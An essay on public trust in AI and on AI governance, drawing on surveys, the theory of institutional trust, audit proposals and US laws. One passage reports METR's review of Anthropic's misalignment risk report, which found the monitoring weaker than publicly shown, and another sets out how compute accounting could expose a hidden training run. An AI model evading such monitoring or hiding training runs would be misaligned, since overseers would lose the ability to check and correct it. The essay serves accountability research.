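| Knowledge of AI and training in it | .11 |
| Concern about risks | −.08 |

The first figure means that if two people are alike on the other three factors but differ by one standard deviation on the institutional one, the model predicts that their trust will differ by .62 standard deviations. This appears at first to support Knowles and Richards strongly, because beliefs about institutions were far more closely associated with trust than knowledge of AI was.

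However, part of the correlation's strength probably comes from the wording of the questions. Someone who says there are enough safeguards to make them feel comfortable with AI, or that they are confident companies will use AI in the public's interest, has almost said that they trust it. When two sets of questions overlap this much, a high correlation partly reflects people answering consistently.

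Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from their survey, which recorded answers at a single point in time. People may trust AI because they believe the law protects them, but people who already like AI may also assume that the law is adequate. A third factor, such as income, may explain both attitudes. In the survey, 69% of people with high incomes considered regulation sufficient, against 28% of those with low incomes, and the high-income group also trusted AI more.

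Most respondents knew very little about the safeguards they were judging. While 43% thought them sufficient, 83% were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Even if all of the other 17% thought the safeguards sufficient, about a quarter of all respondents thought so without knowing of any such rule.

This does not refute the theory, because system trust does not require such knowledge. Few airline passengers, for example, could name an aviation regulator. But it means that people's belief in safeguards is weak evidence about the safeguards themselves. Gillespie and colleagues found no difference in the perceived adequacy of safeguards between countries covered by the European Union's AI Act and other advanced economies. They point out that the Act's first obligations took effect only in February 2025, just after the survey ended.

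Changes over time provide a rough check on whether belief in safeguards leads people to trust AI. Gillespie and colleagues had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in 2022. Across those countries, willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, while belief in safeguards stayed at 4.0. In South Korea, belief in safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0, but willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. In Japan, belief in safeguards rose slightly, but willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.0 to 3.3. Each survey reached different people, and stronger belief in safeguards may have kept trust from falling further in these countries. Still, there is no sign in these figures that trust simply follows belief in safeguards.

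Respondents also said whether each of eight measures would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Between 82% and 86% agreed for seven of the measures, including laws, human oversight and the right to withhold one's data. Assurance by an independent third party had the least support, at 74%, although outside auditors are central to Knowles and Richards's argument. Such answers are weak evidence, because it is easy to agree that a safeguard would be welcome.

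### Trust in institutions generally

A cleaner test would ask people about institutions without mentioning AI, so that their opinion of AI would be less likely to affect their answers. *Conditional Values* comes close to this, using provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries who said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer, and was among the leading predictors in every country. Belief in the legitimacy of institutions predicted whether an answer was favourable only among people with certain combinations of values.

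The two surveys are compatible, since a person can think AI is good for humanity and still refuse to rely on it. But comparing them suggests that the figure of .62 is partly due to the fact that both measures were about AI. Other research falls between the two surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a study in Taiwan in which people with more confidence in government and corporations were more accepting of AI, and a large international comparison in which institutional trust predicted trust in AI.

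According to *Conditional Values*, trust in institutions could affect support for AI in two opposite ways. People may welcome AI because they trust institutions to control it or, like the applicant who expects prejudice from human recruiters, because they distrust those it might replace. The first would raise the correlation between institutional trust and support for AI and the second would lower it, so a weak average could hide strong effects in both directions. The survey cannot separate them because it had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace anyone.

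### Trust in AI and in its makers

Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,259 adults in autumn 2024 for *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*. All participants used some smart or AI-driven technology, such as a chatbot or a smart watch. They separately rated their trust in AI in general, in companies developing AI, and in social media giants on a scale from 1 to 7.

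In each of the twelve countries surveyed, average trust in AI and average trust in AI companies were within 0.2 points of each other. In the United States, they were 3.42 and 3.44. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* stresses how closely the two are related, but similar averages do not show that trust in a company carries over to its products, or the reverse. Social media companies scored lower than AI companies in every country, although the survey gave Google as an example of both. People therefore seem to distinguish between kinds of company, as Kroeger's account of organisational trust would suggest.

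Cvetkovic and colleagues tested psychological factors but did not include laws or safeguards in their statistical models, so their study cannot directly test the institutional explanation. The most consistent of these factors was whether new technologies helped people feel close to others who mattered to them. Its standardised effect ranged from .19 to .40 for trust in AI and from .17 to .40 for trust in the companies. A positive attitude to AI also predicted trust in AI everywhere, which is unsurprising because the attitude questions ask whether AI will benefit society.

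In each country, these factors explained less of the variation in trust in AI companies (11% to 37%) than in trust in AI (28% to 50%). Other factors must therefore account for more of people's trust in the companies. The companies' reputation and the rules they work under are plausible candidates, but the study did not measure either.

### What people say and what they do

All of these studies rely on what people say about their trust, which may differ from how they behave. Gillespie and colleagues found that 54% of people were wary of trusting AI. Yet 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. A company or regulator that tried to raise trust scores could make such mistakes more common. Gillespie and colleagues say the fall in employees' trust since 2022 was probably a healthy adjustment,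 because people had seen the tools make errors.

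## What the theory implies for AI governance

If people judge AI by whether somebody governs it, good regulation that nobody notices will earn little trust. Knowles and Richards argue that people need to know that someone has the skill and resources to examine an AI system and the authority to enforce decisions about it. Their argument leads to four requirements, and a job applicant rejected by a bank's screening software depends on all of them.

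People need rules they can recognise, because otherwise they cannot tell whether software has treated them unfairly. Knowles and Richards note that existing laws on consumer protection, product safety, discrimination and data protection cover most of what worries the public about AI. But these laws are hard to enforce. For example, software can sort applicants by data that correlate with sex or race, and applicants who do not suspect discrimination will not sue.

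Experts therefore need evidence that the applicant lacks, such as records of how the software performed for different groups of people. An institution must also have the power to act on their findings, since an expert who can only publish an article may not change what the bank does. Finally, sanctions must be public, because the applicant cannot distinguish a regulator that does everything in private from one that does nothing.

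Visible sanctions matter to Knowles and Richards because a regulator who publicly withdraws a harmful product is doing facework for AI as an institution. If safety were the only goal, the only reason to make sanctions visible might be to deter other companies.

### Records for outside auditors

Most of Knowles and Richards's practical advice is about evidence. Companies mostly document their AI systems for engineers who buy a component and want to know whether it will work inside a larger product, and for their own ethics boards, which want to know about risks to the company. An outside auditor needs to know about the whole process in which the AI is used, such as how a bank rejects people. The component alone isn't enough to judge by, because a person may correct for its bias, and the system can be unfair even if the component is sound.

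The auditor and the company also need a common language. Fairness has several statistical definitions, and a company that can choose among them has reason to choose one that its software satisfies. Knowles and Richards therefore want standard statistical evidence for legal ideas such as fairness, with notes on the context. They also propose something like case law, in which regulators could use decisions about particular systems as precedents. Until real decisions exist, AI researchers could begin with hypothetical cases. For the documents, Knowles and Richards suggest working with the regulators who would use them to adapt FactSheets, a format that Richards helped develop at IBM.

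Some researchers compare such documents to nutrition labels. Knowles and Richards doubt that ordinary people could use them that way. They also worry that companies would use documents addressed to the public to whitewash their AI, as a new kind of "terms and conditions" for people to accept.

They do not think self-certification is enough either. A company that certifies its own software may be honest, but concern for its reputation gives it only a weak reason to be, because its customer is the bank, which may be satisfied with software that treats applicants badly. Since the guidelines are voluntary, the applicant's protection depends on the good intentions of each company whose software she encounters. An institution with power over all of them could make the careless ones comply too.

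### Claims that outsiders can check

Brundage, Avin and colleagues had approached the same problem a year earlier in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), asking how developers could support their claims about themselves. Kroeger is one of the report's 59 authors, listed forty-third in rough order of contribution. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply endorsement of everything in the report, except for the five lead authors, so its views cannot be attributed to Kroeger alone.

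The report's discussion of trust names Mayer and colleagues and the sociologist Diego Gambetta, but not Kroeger, and it disclaims any contribution to the theory of trust. It does use the aviation example, in which passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. This resembles Kroeger's account of system trust, but the passage credits no one with the idea.

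Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be proved false, for which people can offer evidence and arguments, though not necessarily mathematical proof, about how likely it is to be true. A developer's promise to follow its published rules on data use could qualify, but a promise to act in society's interests is too vague to check. They also use "trust" more narrowly than Kroeger does, to mean the confidence people gain in a claim when they see evidence for it. In Kroeger's sense, people still need trust to deal with what the evidence leaves uncertain.

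The report recommends ten mechanisms for producing or checking such evidence. Four are institutional:

- audits by outsiders
- "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses
- bounties for people who report bias or safety problems
- sharing information about incidents

Three of the proposals concern software. Audit trails record how developers built and used a system, so that investigators can trace the causes of an accident. Interpretability research could help auditors understand what a model is doing, and privacy-preserving methods let developers train models while exposing less personal data. The remaining three concern hardware: chips with better security, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding to give academics enough computing power to test a company's claims by repeating its work.

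Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims, such as how much computing power it used. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor could compare the amount a developer has available with the amount it reports using. Suppose a developer says that it has reported every training run behind a new model, and that these runs used 500,000 chip-hours. The auditor finds in the data centre's records that the developer had 1,000 chips available for thirty days, or 720,000 chip-hours. The chips may have stood idle for the other 220,000 chip-hours, or another team may have used them. If the developer's logs support neither explanation, the auditor has grounds to suspect an unreported run.

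This follows a method common in aviation and nuclear safety, which separates a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two. Here the claim is that there were no other runs, and the evidence is the records. The argument is that if the reported runs and other known uses account for all the available computing power, none was left for a hidden run.

The calculation would be harder in practice because in 2020 developers had no standard way to measure computing use, and a project could mix different kinds of chips or build on an earlier model. Even a perfect match would not show that the model was safe. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that narrow claims are easier to verify, while society usually cares more about broad ones. They add that people may never check a claim even if they could, and that those harmed by a false claim may lack the power to make the developer correct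 it.

An audit also creates a new need for trust, because people who cannot read the logs must now take the auditor's word instead of the developer's. Brundage and colleagues describe four possible forms of auditing. Only auditing by an independent body that can impose penalties with the government's backing clearly includes the power that Knowles and Richards require. The other three are auditing within government, auditing by private experts, and internal audits whose results the company publishes.

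### Who checks what in the United States

Arrangements in the United States meet some of the four requirements, but none yet meets all four. California and New York have AI laws (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026), and Illinois has the first state law to require independent audits of large developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster, July 2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has published a review of Anthropic's risk report. The federal government has a voluntary testing framework, which an executive order called for in June 2026.

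| Arrangement | What is checked | By whom | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Whether developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | State authorities | The frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Whether large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | State authorities, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | The frameworks |
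| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Large developers, every year | Independent auditors | No audits yet |
| METR's review, October 2026 | Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment | METR | The review, without some of the examples METR saw |
| Federal voluntary framework | Leading models, up to 30 days before release | The US government | Very little |

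The California and New York laws give the public rules it can recognise, but each developer writes its own safety framework, and neither law requires an independent audit of it. New York's fines could become a visible but modest sanction. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Illinois will add evidence from outside audits from 2028, and the trust those audits earn will depend partly on what the auditors publish.

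METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows what an outside check can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

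Readers could not have discovered this weakness from the public evidence. METR's review is also more credible because METR admitted it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. But METR is not a regulator and cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

The federal government has that power but keeps its standards hidden. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. The administration was still refusing to explain its AI testing framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing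 Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

The public saw the government force a company to withdraw its products, but cannot see the standards it now uses to judge such products. In Knowles and Richards's account, sanctions build trust partly by showing people what the rules are. If the rules are secret, people cannot tell whether the government is stopping a dangerous AI model or punishing a company it dislikes. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of the tests could help people misuse a model or cheat on the tests. But the government could publish who does the testing, what risks they look for and what happens when a model fails.

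### How trust in auditors could become dangerous

Kroeger's work suggests that trust in AI could escalate and then collapse even if every large developer had an independent auditor and a strong regulator. He described this pattern for expert systems in 2015, using the financial crisis as his example. Trust escalates vertically when people trust the system too much, and horizontally when more and more people come to trust it.

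Kroeger argues that these spirals look stable for the same reason that they can collapse. System trust is usually more distant than trust between people, so it lacks some of the safeguards of personal trust. For example, someone who lends money to a neighbour may notice that the neighbour has stopped going to work, but an investor who owns a small share of thousands of mortgages may notice nothing until the payments stop. Until then, the investor's trust looks sound, and others may copy it.

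People try to avoid this danger by introducing impersonal rules so that less depends on trust. Kroeger finds it ironic that these rules may make the whole system less stable. For instance, if a rule allows pension funds to buy only highly rated bonds, a fund need not trust a banker's judgement, but every fund under the rule now depends on the ratings.

Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay, show how hard it can be to reverse such dependence. Löbler (2014) used Giddens's ideas to analyse the agencies' role in the financial crisis. *Resilient Blunderers*, a study summarised on JEPP Online, examines why the agencies kept their authority after repeated and costly failures. It argues that past policy mistakes and unintended developments had created dilemmas for regulators, and that the agencies' failures entrenched their role.

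AI auditing could go the same way, though this is an inference from Kroeger's theory and not his own claim. Suppose a few auditors examine all the leading models. A bank buys a model because it passed an audit, an insurer accepts the bank's software for the same reason, and another state recognises the certificate to save the cost of its own examination. Trust has then spread horizontally, although only the original auditor has checked anything. It has also grown vertically if people take a certificate for passing particular tests to mean that the model is safe in general. Those who pass on the result could easily leave out a warning like METR's, that its methods might miss a higher risk.

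If the auditors share a seriously flawed method, they could all approve dangerous models. Regulators might then find it hard to replace the auditors, because the law would require audits that few others could perform.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that somebody must hold auditors to account. They suggest reputation may help, as it does in financial accounting, where companies prefer credible auditors. They also discuss licensing auditors and creating a "regulatory market", in which the government sets the results it wants and private bodies compete to design the oversight. Competition might reduce dependence on a few auditors, but it could reward lenient ones if developers choose and pay them. The report leaves open whether developers, large companies or taxpayers should pay.

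Checks that bypass the official auditors may offer better protection. Bounties reward outsiders who report faults the auditors missed, legal protection makes it safer for employees to speak up, and academics with enough computing power can repeat important tests. These checks would keep some people close enough to the systems to notice when the certificates are wrong.

### Whether governance should aim at trust

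Because excessive trust is dangerous, governance could aim to make AI trustworthy without also trying to increase people's trust in it. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, argue that conditional distrust can be valuable in itself when people express it through appropriate channels, because it helps to prevent misconduct. They discuss public authorities' use of algorithms, including the Dutch tax authorities' algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, which was biased against people with lower incomes and ethnic minorities. More public trust in that algorithm would probably have made the bias harder to expose.

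Lahusen and colleagues recommend "watchful trust" rather than general distrust. Maggetti (2026) describes this in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* as trust tempered by vigilant oversight. He points out that both trust and distrust can be unwarranted. People who distrust a good system lose its benefits, while those who trust a bad one may let errors and abuses go unchecked.

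The job applicant can hardly be watchful about software she does not know the bank is using. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies produce a culture of trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can more easily risk trusting a government that courts can overrule and elections can remove. Auditors could make trust less risky for the applicant in the same way, by being suspicious on her behalf. Knowles and Richards's proposals are compatible with watchful trust because they assign the watching to people with the skill to do it.

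They would still object to pursuing trustworthiness alone, because they think that having to earn trust forces an organisation to improve. But people often cannot check what a company tells them, as with the certified advertisements in Kroeger and colleagues' experiment, so a company that wants trust may improve only its publicity. Auditors who check its statements and regulators who punish false ones would give it a reason to improve its systems.

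Regulators should aim for trust that responds to evidence, rather than simply for more trust. A bad audit should make people more cautious and make banks look for different software, which can only happen if auditors publish failures as well as passes. The companies that make the software will probably resist, because a published failure damages trust in them even if it builds trust in AI as an institution.
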